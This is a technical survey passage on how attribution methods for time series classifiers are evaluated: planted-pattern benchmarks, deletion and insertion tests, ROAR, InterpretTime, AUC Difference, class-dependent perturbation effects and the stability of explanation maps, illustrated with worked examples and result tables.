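*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* also used the 2020 generator, to make three datasets with 20 channels, 100 steps and a planted box covering 5% of the cells. A ridge classifier, a linear model with one weight per cell, classified all three perfectly. It ignores the order of the steps, so shuffling them in the same way for every series would not affect it. Its weights also matched the planted box almost perfectly.

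ROCKET with SHAP did less well. The table gives AUPRC, with the classifier's accuracy in brackets:

| | Pseudo-periodic | Gaussian | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge weights | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) |
| SHAP, one ROCKET per channel | 0.99 (99%) | 0.91 (72%) | 0.49 (95%) |
| SHAP, channels joined end to end | 0.99 (100%) | 0.16 (72%) | 0.29 (73%) |
| Random map | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

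The low scores in the third row are weak evidence about SHAP, because a classifier that is right only 72% of the time has probably not learned the pattern. Ismail and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting only accurate networks. But low accuracy does not explain every low score, since SHAP reached only 0.49 on the autoregressive data when the classifiers were 95% accurate. The setup also favoured SHAP, because the segments lined up exactly with the edges of the planted box, and each channel had its own classifier, so none could confuse one channel with another.

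The paper recommends against testing classifiers or explanations on these datasets, because adding a constant to a block of cells creates a difference that a model can detect without using temporal information. This is a good reason not to generalise from them to heartbeats or engine sounds, but there is still little reason to trust a method with subtler patterns if it cannot locate a constant shift when explaining an accurate network.

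### Whether the classifier uses the planted cells

A more basic objection is that the mask describes the data, not the classifier that an attribution is supposed to explain. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* that the 2020 benchmark wrongly assumes a network uses all of the planted signal and nothing else.

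The assumption that a network uses all of the signal need not hold for the Gaussian version of Middle Box. Each planted cell equals +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of nine such cells has noise with a standard deviation of 1/3, so its sign gives the correct class 99.9% of the time. A network that used only nine of the box's more than 875 cells would therefore pass the 95% accuracy requirement, but a perfectly faithful map of it would have a recall of about 1%.

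A network may also use cells outside the mask. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that a trained network is not guaranteed to use the planted features, and *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example in which the planted importance scores disagree with a small network's learned decision boundary. The generator can also create accidental clues. In one of the datasets of Baer and colleagues, each series has 150 steps, and its level is raised by 2 for 30 steps in one class and for 60 steps in the other. If each series is then rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the steps outside the raised stretch average −0.31 in one class and −0.57 in the other. Those steps now carry information about the class, but the mask labels them irrelevant.

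On this dataset, Integrated Gradients had a normalised AUPRC of −0.10, worse than chance, for the class with the longer stretch on both networks tested (ResNet and InceptionTime). Baer and colleagues suggest instead that the methods mark the points where the level changes rather than the whole stretch. If the classifier measures the distance between the two edges, a map that marks only the edges correctly shows what the classifier uses, even though it doesn't match the mask.

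Their other datasets contained planted pulses, sine waves and ramps, with classes that differed only in the height or length of the pattern. Besides Integrated Gradients, they tested plain gradients and occlusion, but not SHAP, DeepLIFT or RISE. They compared the overlap with the mask against a removal test, which measures how much more the prediction degrades when the highest-scored steps are removed first than when the lowest-scored steps are removed first. Overlap was better for the class with the higher or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, while the removal test gave better results for the other class in six. Within each class, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

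This disagreement does not show which test is wrong. The mask may not mark what the classifier uses, for the reasons above. The removal test also has a problem here, because every series in both classes contains a pattern. Once the pattern is removed, the classifier still has to choose a class. For series from the class it defaults to, the predicted probability of that class falls little, however good the map is.

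A mask over time steps cannot always serve as the known answer. In the synthetic data of Brüsch and colleagues, the sine waves that determine the class run through the whole series, so the mask would have to mark every step, and every attribution map would then have a precision of 1.

Tests with planted patterns assume that an accurate classifier must use the patterns if nothing else distinguishes the classes. Baer (2026) states this assumption in *xaitimesynth* and warns that it fails when the generator leaves other clues. Even when it holds, it supports precision as a measure much better than recall. An accurate classifier has to use some planted cells but not necessarily all of them, so a correct map may have low recall. Low precision means that the map credits cells without information about the class, so either the map is wrong or the classifier has fitted noise. The finding about confused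 channels is one of low precision, so it cannot be explained by networks using only part of the signal.

### Patterns that require time

In response to the constant shift, Turbé and colleagues built a dataset with six channels of 500 steps, or one second of data. Each channel carries a slow sine wave. The generator picks two channels at random and adds a 100-step burst of faster oscillation to each at a random position. The burst frequencies, f₁ and f₂, lie between 10 and 50 Hz, and the class depends on whether f₁ + f₂ is at least 60 Hz. Each of the other four channels has a 50% chance of containing a square wave as a distractor.

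The average level of a channel no longer helps to identify the class. If one burst has a frequency of 30 Hz, the class depends entirely on whether the other is below 30 Hz, so a classifier needs both. One that used a single burst would be right about 75% of the time. But a 50 Hz burst contains ten cycles, and a network could probably measure its frequency from two or three, so the objection about unused signal still applies. This is one reason Turbé and colleagues did not score maps by their overlap with the bursts. They instead removed cells from the inputs of networks trained to handle missing parts. On this dataset, Shapley sampling came first or joint first on all three networks.

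Baer's *xaitimesynth*, a Python package from March 2026, is meant to save research groups from each writing their own generator. Users choose a background and a pattern for each class, and the package produces the series and their masks. It can give each channel a separate pattern, which would suit a new test of the confused channels, and it includes AUPRC and seven other measures of agreement with the mask. It does not rank attribution methods, and users still have to check that the classes differ only in the planted pattern.

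### Taking the truth from the classifier

Another response is to derive the answer key from the classifier instead of the data. *AttributionLab* uses a hand-built network, so the relevant features are known in advance, much as they are for the four-cell classifier. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) rejects comparison with an ideal explanation and proposes a measure that requires neither an answer key nor a test of how sensitive the model is to changed inputs.

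Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (September 2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, keep a trained classifier and measure what it responds to. They start from computer-generated birds whose species depends on their combination of parts, such as a beak, a tail and wings. They reduce each bird to a silhouette and record the distance from its centre to each point along the outline. This gives a series of up to 1,251 steps, in which each visible part corresponds to a stretch of the outline.

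To find the importance of a part, they delete it from the picture, compute the series again, and record the change in the classifier's score:

g = f(x) − f(x without the part)

A bird without a tail still has a complete outline, so there is no gap to fill with zeros or averages. The known answers also stay valid when the classifier is mediocre, as MultiRocket was here, with an F1 score (the balance of precision and recall) of only 0.63 over 47 species.

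Three measures compare each map with the known answer. Similarity is the overlap between the two after scaling, with 1 for a perfect match. The ranking score is the chance that the map ranks a relevant step above a randomly chosen one, which is 0.5 for a map no better than chance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the map's distribution of importance over the steps differs from the known one, so lower is better.

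| | Similarity | Ranking | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, 1,000 masks | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.790 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.907 |
| TSHAP, better of two versions | 0.424 | 0.490 | 1.055 |
| KernelSHAP, each step a player | 0.007 | 0.500 | 5.315 |

RISE came first on all three measures. The ranking column is the strongest evidence, because the comparison includes no flat or random map against which to judge a similarity of 0.522 or a divergence of 0.790. The time series test left out DeepLIFT, which cannot explain MultiRocket.

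KernelSHAP's similarity of 0.007 seems to result from its settings. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues ran it with default settings, and recent versions of the SHAP library keep only ten features by default. If the true importance were spread evenly over 1,251 steps, a map with ten non-zero steps could overlap with it by at most 10/1,251, or 0.008. The researchers instead suggest that KernelSHAP fails because it treats neighbouring steps as independent, and that a small background set may have made this worse. A fairer test would use segments as features and remove the ten-feature limit.

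Their answer key is also biased because it is computed by deleting one part at a time. In the four-cell example, single deletions give 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, while the exact Shapley values are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. After scaling, the similarity between the two is 0.91, so a perfect Shapley estimate would lose points because Shapley values measure something different. When the evidence is redundant, as with the ten abnormal heartbeats, the key is zero everywhere, so no attribution can earn credit.

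The same study's test on tabular data shows how much the form of the deletion matters. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lowered one feature at a time by a hundredth of its range, which is nearly the definition of a gradient. Plain gradients had a similarity of 0.980, against 0.636 for DeepLIFT and 0.601 for KernelSHAP, which both measure the difference from a distant baseline.

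## Tests that remove parts of real series

Real recordings have no mask of relevant cells, and exact Shapley values usually require too much computation. Most comparisons on real data therefore change the parts of a series that a map ranks highest and measure how the classifier's output changes. Petsiuk and colleagues preferred such tests to comparing maps with boxes people draw around objects, because a correct map may highlight the background.

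### Deletion and insertion on the four cells

Deletion removes cells from the series, and insertion restores them to an uninformative series. Both tests start with the highest-scoring cells and plot the output against the share of cells changed. The area under the curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

The four-cell classifier, f = max(0, a + b − 1) + 0.5c with a = 2 and the other cells at 1, is simple enough to draw both curves by hand. With zeros as the replacement, two plausible rankings give these outputs:

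| Cells changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, order a, b, c, d | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Deletion, order a, c, b, d | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Insertion, order a, b, c, d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.69 |
| Insertion, order a, c, b, d | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.56 |

Each area comes from joining the points with straight lines, and each cell is a quarter of the series. The first row's area is (1.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.56.

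Even when both tests are run correctly, deletion favours the order a, c, b, d and insertion favours a, b, c, d. Cell b adds a full point to the score only while a is visible, so restoring b right after a raises the score by a point, but removing b right after a has no effect.

The insertion area minus the deletion area is 1.125 for both orders because b and c have the same Shapley value, 0.5. When the score is zero at the baseline and is a sum of terms that involve at most two cells each, two numbers add up to twice the sum of any set's Shapley values: the score when only that set is visible, and the drop in score when only that set is missing. A pair inside the set counts in both numbers. A pair with one cell inside counts only in the drop, which matches the half share that the Shapley value gives that cell. Ranking by exact Shapley values therefore gives the largest possible difference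 between the areas, as long as the test and the Shapley values use the same replacement. Terms with three or more cells can break this result.

Petsiuk and colleagues replaced missing pixels differently in each test. The insertion test started from a blurred image, because a classifier might mistake an oval patch on a blank canvas for a balloon. The deletion test used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. Both problems also occur in time series. Time steps restored onto a flat line have sharp edges, and interpolating across a short gap in a smooth signal leaves the signal almost intact.

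The shape of a map may also affect its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a study of images, argues that deletion favours maps that mark small regions sharply, and that insertion favours spread-out maps such as those from RISE. Mercier and colleagues suggest that for time series, insertion instead favours spiky gradient maps, although TimeREISE's smooth maps had the best average on both tests.

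### Early results by architecture

In the 2019 comparison that Šimić and colleagues summarised, the best method depended on the network. Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, replaced the highest-scoring time steps in ten datasets and measured the loss of accuracy. When they replaced the steps with zeros, the loss for a small convolutional network was 0.48 if DeepLIFT ranked the steps, 0.25 if SHAP did and 0.17 if the ranking was random. On ResNets, DeepLIFT and SHAP tied at 0.29.

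For an LSTM, DeepLIFT's loss was exactly 0.00 for all four ways of altering the series, although replacing random steps with zeros gave a loss of 0.13. An exact zero looks like a failed computation. The test altered only steps whose scores exceeded a cut-off, so a map of identical scores would leave the series unchanged. SHAP's developers later saw maps of zeros for LSTMs, as described earlier.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

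In a removal test, the classifier's output may fall because a series with gaps is unlike those it was trained on, even if the removed steps carried no evidence. Comparing the fall with that from random removals partly corrects for this, but not if the classifier is more sensitive to some patterns of gaps than to others.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-ranked inputs from both the training and the test data, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy means the removed inputs were informative. ROAR repeats the training five times for each attribution method and level of removal, so comparing six methods at nine levels means training 270 networks for each dataset and architecture.

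ROAR measures a property of the dataset, while an attribution is supposed to explain one trained classifier. Suppose an ECG contains ten abnormal beats and the classifier uses only the first. A faithful map highlights that beat. After ROAR removes it from every ECG, the new network learns to use the second beat and is just as accurate, so the faithful map looks worthless. The 2018 paper notes that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is gone. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on baselines for image explanations, also distinguishes between explaining a particular model and finding the key features of the dataset.

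Redundancy makes old ROAR results hard to interpret too. On a set of small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when DeepSHAP or Integrated Gradients chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone. Smoother maps did better. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method improved its result to match the best, so ROAR was partly measuring smoothness.

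### InterpretTime

Turbé and colleagues avoid retraining the classifier by replacing random blocks of each series with Gaussian noise during the original training. The blocks are one to seven steps long and cover up to 80% of the series, and the share covered varies by batch. The test then removes steps by replacing them with the same kind of noise, so the classifier has already been trained on series with similar gaps.

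The test, called InterpretTime, uses only cells with positive scores:

1. Replace the top 5% of these cells with noise, then the top 15%, and so on up to 100%.
2. After each replacement, compute the relative fall in the probability of the predicted class, (S(x) − S(x̄)) / S(x), where x is the original series and x̄ the corrupted one.
3. Plot the falls against the share of all cells replaced. The area under this curve is the main score, and here larger is better.

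Each curve continues as a flat line from the last measured fall to the right-hand edge of the plot, which favours maps that concentrate their positive scores on few cells. Suppose two maps both end with a fall of 0.9, one after replacing 10% of the cells and the other after 60%, and each curve rises in a straight line until then. The areas under the curves are 0.045 + 0.81 = 0.855 for the first map and 0.27 + 0.36 = 0.63 for the second.

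A second measure also replaces cells from the bottom of the ranking upwards, which should do little harm. If A is the area from the top and B the area from the bottom, the combined score is

A(1 − B) / (A + 1 − B)

This resembles the harmonic mean of A and 1 − B but leaves out the usual factor of 2, so it cannot exceed 0.5.

Training with noise only partly solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The training gaps fall at random, whereas the test puts gaps where a map marks the evidence, and these can join into stretches longer than seven steps. InterpretTime also explains a network that has learned to handle missing data. Such a network may rely more on redundant evidence than one trained without noise, so the results may not carry over to ordinary networks.

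### Six methods on three networks

Turbé and colleagues (2023) tested a convolutional network, a bidirectional LSTM and a transformer on three datasets: the synthetic one with two planted bursts, the FordA engine recordings, and 6,877 twelve-lead ECGs. Of the ECGs, 1,857 showed right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal. They cleaned each ECG and averaged its beats into a single beat per lead, which removes the redundancy of repeated beats.

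The six methods were DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling, all from Captum. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP used 50 random test series as baselines, and the others used the average series. These are the main scores:

| | DeepLIFT | DeepSHAP | GradientSHAP | Integrated Gradients | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
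| LSTM, synthetic | 0.381 | 0.439 | 0.392 | 0.480 | 0.291 | **0.554** | 0.302 |
| LSTM, FordA | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.283 | 0.364 | 0.207 | **0.380** | 0.181 |
| LSTM, ECG | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.262 | 0.326 | 0.099 | **0.348** | 0.088 |
| Convolutional, synthetic | 0.626 | 0.717 | 0.673 | 0.659 | 0.335 | **0.757** | 0.312 |
| Convolutional, FordA | 0.483 | 0.487 | 0.419 | 0.485 | 0.247 | **0.499** | 0.214 |
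| Convolutional, ECG | 0.280 | **0.465** | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.025 | 0.341 | 0.047 |
| Transformer, synthetic | 0.652 | 0.800 | **0.943** | 0.929 | 0.362 | **0.943** | 0.407 |
| Transformer, FordA | 0.309 | 0.330 | 0.382 | 0.438 | 0.272 | **0.650** | 0.248 |
| Transformer, ECG | 0.441 | 0.539 | 0.584 | 0.581 | 0.150 | **0.619** | 0.156 |

Shapley sampling came first or joint first in eight of the nine cases. The exception was the convolutional network on ECGs, where DeepSHAP came first with 0.465 against 0.341. On the combined score, which also counts how well a map finds the least important cells, DeepSHAP beat Shapley sampling on all three datasets for the convolutional network (0.259 against 0.194 on FordA). Shapley sampling was best on both scores for the other two networks.

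These scores have no error estimates, so small gaps mean little. On FordA, four methods scored within 0.016 of each other for the convolutional network. Shapley sampling had a much clearer lead for the transformer on FordA, scoring 0.650 against 0.438 for Integrated Gradients. It also needed the most computation of the six methods. At Captum's default of 25 orders, explaining one synthetic series with 3,000 cells takes 75,000 classifier runs.

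KernelSHAP scored below the random ranking in four of the nine cases, even though it estimates the same kind of value as Shapley sampling. The most likely cause is too few samples. Captum's default of 25 is far too few for 3,000 cells, and undersampling would also produce the sparse ECG map without a clear region that Turbé and colleagues describe. The result is therefore weak evidence about how KernelSHAP performs with 20 windows and enough samples.

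Integrated Gradients beat DeepLIFT by a wide margin on the LSTM on every dataset. If the network used PyTorch's built-in LSTM layer, Captum passed ordinary gradients through it, so this result would not test DeepLIFT's own rules. DeepLIFT also came fifth of six on the transformer on every dataset. Averaging over many baselines, as DeepSHAP does, improved on DeepLIFT in eight of the nine cases. The study explained probabilities after the softmax, while DeepLIFT's inventors advise explaining the score before it, which may also have hurt DeepLIFT's results.

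Turbé and colleagues also examined the best maps for the ECG classifier. Shapley sampling marked a compact region that matches one of the shapes cardiologists use to diagnose the block. But the classifier relied almost entirely on one lead, while doctors also use criteria based on others.

This study did not include RISE. The TimeREISE comparison included neither SHAP nor DeepLIFT, and the 2026 bird-outline benchmark ran RISE and KernelSHAP without DeepLIFT. Combining these results into one ranking would mean comparing scores from different networks, replacements and tests. None of these studies used a time series foundation model (a large network pretrained on many kinds of series), so how the methods rank on such models is an open question.

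### Ranking steps and measuring their effect

Removal tests mostly check whether the scores rank the cells correctly, but Turbé and colleagues also checked the size of the scores. If the positive scores sum to 1 and the top few cells account for 0.3, removing those cells should lower the classifier's output by 30% as much as removing all the positive cells does. None of the methods matched this proportion, and the size of the mismatch varied with the network and the dataset. A cell with a score of 0.1 was more important than one with 0.05, but did not necessarily account for 10% of the prediction.

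Exact Shapley values would fail this check too. In the four-cell example, a's Shapley value is 1.5 of the total 2.5, or 60%, but setting a to zero lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5, or by 80%. The extra 20 percentage points are b's Shapley value, since b adds nothing once a is gone. The check relies on effects adding up, so a map can miss the line because of sampling error or because the classifier combines its inputs. Either way, users shouldn't read a score as the percentage by which the output would fall.

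### Removal works better for one class than for another

The result of a removal test also depends on how the classifier responds to the replacement values. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) suspected that classifiers associate a value such as zero with a particular class. Replacing important steps with zeros would then support a prediction of that class instead of weakening it. This could explain why so many predictions do not change in these tests. According to Baer and colleagues, Schlegel and Keim (2023) tried 16 replacement strategies in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, and on most datasets at most 60% of the predicted labels changed.

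Baer and colleagues trained a ResNet and InceptionTime on four datasets: FordA, FordB, Wafer (sensor readings from chip manufacturing) and ElectricDevices. They explained 300 test series from each class with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and occlusion, then replaced 2% of the steps at a time until they had replaced half. They used the degradation score from their work on planted patterns, which is the average gap between the probability curves for removing the least and the most important steps first. If the probability after three removals is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 with the least important steps first, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 with the most important first, the gaps are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6 and the score is 0.5. A negative score means that, on average, the probability fell further when the steps ranked least important were removed first.

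They then subtract a penalty for uneven results. For two classes,

adjusted score = average score − ½ × |score for class 1 − score for class 0|

With equal numbers of series in each class, this is exactly the score of the worse class. The better class's score therefore follows from the two published numbers:

| Two-class data, network, method, replacement | Average | Worse class | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|
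| FordA, InceptionTime, occlusion, zeros | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordA, InceptionTime, Integrated Gradients, zeros | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.346 |
| FordA, InceptionTime, GradientSHAP, zeros | 0.149 | 0.000 | 0.298 |
| FordB, InceptionTime, occlusion, Gaussian noise | 0.182 | 0.026 | 0.338 |
| Wafer, ResNet, occlusion, local average | 0.329 | 0.038 | 0.620 |

On FordA, occlusion ranks ahead of Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP on average, but the whole ranking comes from one class. For the other class, all three are indistinguishable from a random ordering on this test. The averages would also change with the mix of classes. A method that scores 0.4 on one class and 0 on the other averages 0.2 on balanced data, but 0.36 if the first class makes up 90% of the test set and 0.04 if it makes up 10%. ElectricDevices, with seven classes, was less affected. Occlusion on InceptionTime with local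 averages fell only from 0.290 to 0.229, though Baer and colleagues warn that averaging over all pairs of classes may hide part of the effect.

The ranking of the methods can depend on what replaces the removed steps. In two tests of the same maps for the ResNet on Wafer, occlusion had the best average score of the five methods when the local average replaced the removed steps, and the worst, −0.164, when Gaussian noise did. GradientSHAP scored best with noise, at 0.084.

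Baer and colleagues infer that the classifier's learned bias is the cause. Their experiments with constant values from −2 to 2 support this, since the best constant differed between datasets and networks, and negative constants often gave negative adjusted scores. But Baer and colleagues did not rule out real differences in the maps. In their follow-up on planted patterns, the removal test tended to favour the class whose maps matched the pattern less well. For a ResNet on sine waves of two heights, occlusion's overlap with the planted waves was 0.308 for the low class and 0.681 for the high class, while the degradation scores with zeros were 0.561 for the low class and 0.231 for the high class.

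The practical advice from the first study is to report results by class and to try several replacements that push predictions towards different classes.

### AUC Difference

AUC Difference, as Papadeas and colleagues describe it, selects a replacement for each series. It averages the training series of each class, runs the classifier on these averages, and picks the one that gets the lowest probability for the class being explained. Deletion copies values from this "opposite" series into the original, starting with the highest-ranked steps. Insertion starts from the opposite series and copies the original values back. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, and the ideal is 1.

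Replacing values this way should move the prediction towards another class, whatever the series' original class. It works best when the series in a class are aligned in time, as recordings of the same gesture are. The average of engine recordings that start at arbitrary moments is close to a flat line, so the test is then much like replacing steps with their mean. The opposite series also has no noise, so it may be as unlike the classifier's training data as a line of zeros.

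The treatment of negative scores differs as well. InterpretTime ignores cells with negative scores, while AUC Difference ranks cells by absolute size. Suppose a classifier gives a class a probability of 0.7 when two segments p and q are both hidden, p raises it by 0.2, and q lowers it by 0.3. The correct map is +0.2 for p and −0.3 for q. AUC Difference removes q first because its score is larger in absolute size:

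| Order | Deletion: probability | Insertion: probability | AUC Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, then p (the correct map) | 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 | −0.25 |
| p, then q (a map that gives q zero) | 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 | +0.25 |

The wrong map scores better. InterpretTime would replace only p, so it could not distinguish the two maps. A test that removed positive segments in descending order and then negative ones would at least account for an expected rise in probability at the end, which neither of these tests does.

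In the segmentation study by Papadeas and colleagues, the two tests gave the best scores to different SHAP baselines for MiniRocket on the GunPoint gestures. With the average series as the baseline, InterpretTime's corruption lowered the accuracy slightly, but the accuracy then rose again and never fell to the level of guessing. The probability curve stayed nearly flat, so InterpretTime gave the map a score near zero. Papadeas and colleagues had not trained their classifiers on noise because, in preliminary tests, this made classifiers other than neural networks less accurate. Without that training, InterpretTime's results varied with the replacement used, and they conclude that the method may suit only deep networks. This is a serious restriction because MiniRocket and its relatives are among the most accurate classifiers.

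### Why two reasonable tests can disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a general account of such conflicts. They call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if, for some prediction, the criteria rank two explanations in opposite orders. They prove this for three widely used criteria. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the selected features are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those features are kept. These are the deletion and insertion tests stopped at one point. In the toy example, selecting {a, b} gives a comprehensiveness of 2.0 and a sufficiency of 0.5, while selecting {a, c} gives 2.5 and 1.0. {a, c} is therefore better on comprehensiveness, which should be high, and {a, b} is better on sufficiency, which should be low.

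Their third criterion, infidelity, is the squared difference between the change in output that a map predicts and the actual change. Which of two maps scores better can depend on which cells the test hides. For example, the exact Shapley values are (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) and the single drops are (2, 1, 0.5, 0). If the test hides one random cell at a time, the single drops have no error and the Shapley values have an average squared error of 0.125. If it hides all four cells together, the Shapley values predict the fall of 2.5 exactly, while the single drops predict 3.5, for a squared error of 1.

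Shanklin and colleagues break every criterion of this type into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the responses into one number. InterpretTime and AUC Difference differ in the first two. InterpretTime compares the series with noisy copies, and an explanation does well if altering cells with positive scores causes a relative fall in the response. AUC Difference uses copies that drift towards another class, and an explanation does well if altering cells with large scores of either sign causes a fall. ROAR does not fit the scheme, because it changes the model as well as the input. The two measures in MotionBench-XAI differ in all three choices, and different explanation methods came first under each on most of its real data.

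On this view, an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the model's behaviour. This definition does not settle the three choices, which have to be made according to the explanation's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues study the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which list the principal reasons for the refusal. They examine a bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons by their average Shapley contribution, and find that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but not others.

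An engineer who wants to know whether an alarm would have sounded without one sensor needs a deletion test that replaces that sensor's data with values resembling its normal readings. A cardiologist choosing which five seconds of a long ECG to show a colleague needs an insertion test, which checks whether those seconds are enough for the diagnosis. A benchmark score that averages the two tests does not measure either property precisely.

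## How stable the scores are

A removal test takes each map as given. But if rerunning a method on the same ECG puts a different heartbeat at the top, the two maps cannot both be right, however well either does on the test. Four kinds of change can alter a map:

| What changes | What stays the same | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| The method's random draws | Classifier and input | Standard deviation of each score over repeated runs |
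| The input, by slight noise or a time shift | Classifier and method | Maximum sensitivity for noise, equivariance for shifts (both defined below) |
| The classifier's training seed | Training data, input and method | Spread of the scores over retrained models, or how often two features swap order |
| The attribution method | Classifier and input | Rank correlation, or overlap of the top-scored parts |

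### Rerunning the same method

RISE's sampling error is easy to work out for the four cells. If masks keep each cell half the time, about 50 out of 100 masks keep b. Over those masks the classifier's output is 0, 0.5, 2 or 2.5 with equal probability, depending on whether a and c are visible. The outputs have a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.03, so b's score has a standard error of 1.03 / √50 = 0.146. With 10,000 masks, it is 0.015. (This assumes dividing by the number of masks that kept b. Dividing by the expected number, as the original RISE does, gives 0.19 for 100 masks.)

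The irrelevant cell d has an expected score of 1.00, 0.25 below b's. With 100 masks, the error on b alone is more than half that gap. The errors on b and d partly cancel because the two cells share many masks, but d still ranks above b in about 2% of runs.

Permutation sampling credits b with either 0 or 1 in each random order, and c with 0.5 every time. With 100 orders, b's standard error is 0.05, and the standard errors of c and d are zero. Those 100 orders take about 400 classifier runs, so it is slightly fairer to give RISE 400 masks. RISE's error on b then falls to 0.073, but its scores for b and d still differ by only 0.25, while their Shapley values differ by 0.5.

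RISE is noisier than permutation sampling because it averages whole outputs. A mask that keeps c also keeps or hides a and b at random, so their effect of up to 2 points goes into c's average. Permutation sampling subtracts two outputs that differ only in the cell being revealed, so anything the other cells add to both outputs cancels. This matters most when evidence is spread out. If each of 100 segments adds 0.01 to the model's output, one random order gives every segment its exact value. RISE needs about 800 masks to reduce a segment's standard error to half of the 0.005 gap between its score and an irrelevant segment's score.

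DeepLIFT with a fixed baseline has no sampling noise because it runs the network on the same two series and does the same backward pass every time. It therefore also repeats any error from its layer rules exactly. DeepSHAP repeats its map only if the background series stay the same, and GradientSHAP draws new noise, baselines and points on each run. Fixing the random seed makes any of these methods repeatable without removing the sampling error, which users can see by comparing several seeds.

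### Adding noise to the input

If E(x) is the map for the series x, its maximum sensitivity within a radius r is

max-sensitivity(x) = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with a mean. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends looking at both, since an average can hide one large deviation. Nobody can check every x′, so software usually tries a random sample, as *DocXEval* (2026) does for models that read documents. The largest change it finds may be smaller than the true maximum, but never larger.

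Sensitivity also depends on scale, since multiplying every score by ten makes a map ten times as sensitive without changing the scores' ranking. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) therefore warns against comparing methods whose maps have different ranges, and describes relative measures based on percentage changes.

Höllig and colleagues tested how much explanations change under noise in XTSC-Bench, their 2023 benchmark of planted patterns. They used maximum and average sensitivity, which they took from a general evaluation library. This is common practice. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) counts 52 measures in the frameworks it reviews, only two of which were designed for time series. Höllig and colleagues explained only classifiers that were more than 90% accurate. On single-channel series, explanations from methods that alter the input,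 such as occlusion, changed less under noise than those from methods that show a similar series with another label. No method was best overall. The benchmark included GradientSHAP but not DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP or RISE.

Rezaei and Liu did compare DeepLIFT with two SHAP variants, using Captum. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the input's own, and averaged the change in the map over ten noisy copies. These are the results for a ResNet, in ten-thousandths (lower is steadier):

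| Data | Change in classifier's probability | DeepLIFT | GradientSHAP | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 73.7 | 3.7 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Engine recordings (FordA) | 2.5 | 12.6 | 81.6 | 108.8 |
| Hand gestures (GunPoint) | 15.2 | 129.5 | 174.9 | 201.9 |
| Heartbeats (ECG5000) | 4.2 | 35.5 | 160.5 | 237.5 |
| Kitchen appliances | 5.1 | 1.7 | 30.1 | 87.3 |

DeepLIFT changed the least of the three methods on every dataset. With InceptionTime, it also changed less than GradientSHAP on all five. But the test doesn't separate sensitivity to noise from randomness in the methods themselves. GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP draw new random samples for each noisy copy, so their maps would have changed even without the noise. Rezaei and Liu mostly used default settings, and Captum's default of 25 samples is far too few for KernelSHAP on series this long. A fairer test would also rerun each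 method on the unaltered series and report how much more the maps change when noise is added.

Rezaei and Liu divide the distance between two maps by the number of steps. If the distance is the usual square root of summed squares, a longer series gets a lower score for the same typical change per step. Correcting for this gives KernelSHAP a typical change of 0.25 per step on GunPoint (150 steps) and 0.24 on FordA (500 steps). The two datasets are unrelated, but their figures would be this close if the maps were mostly sampling noise.

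Stability also depended on the domain. DeepLIFT's map of FordA changed by 12.6 when computed over time steps but only by 1.1 over frequencies, where the evidence is concentrated in a few components.

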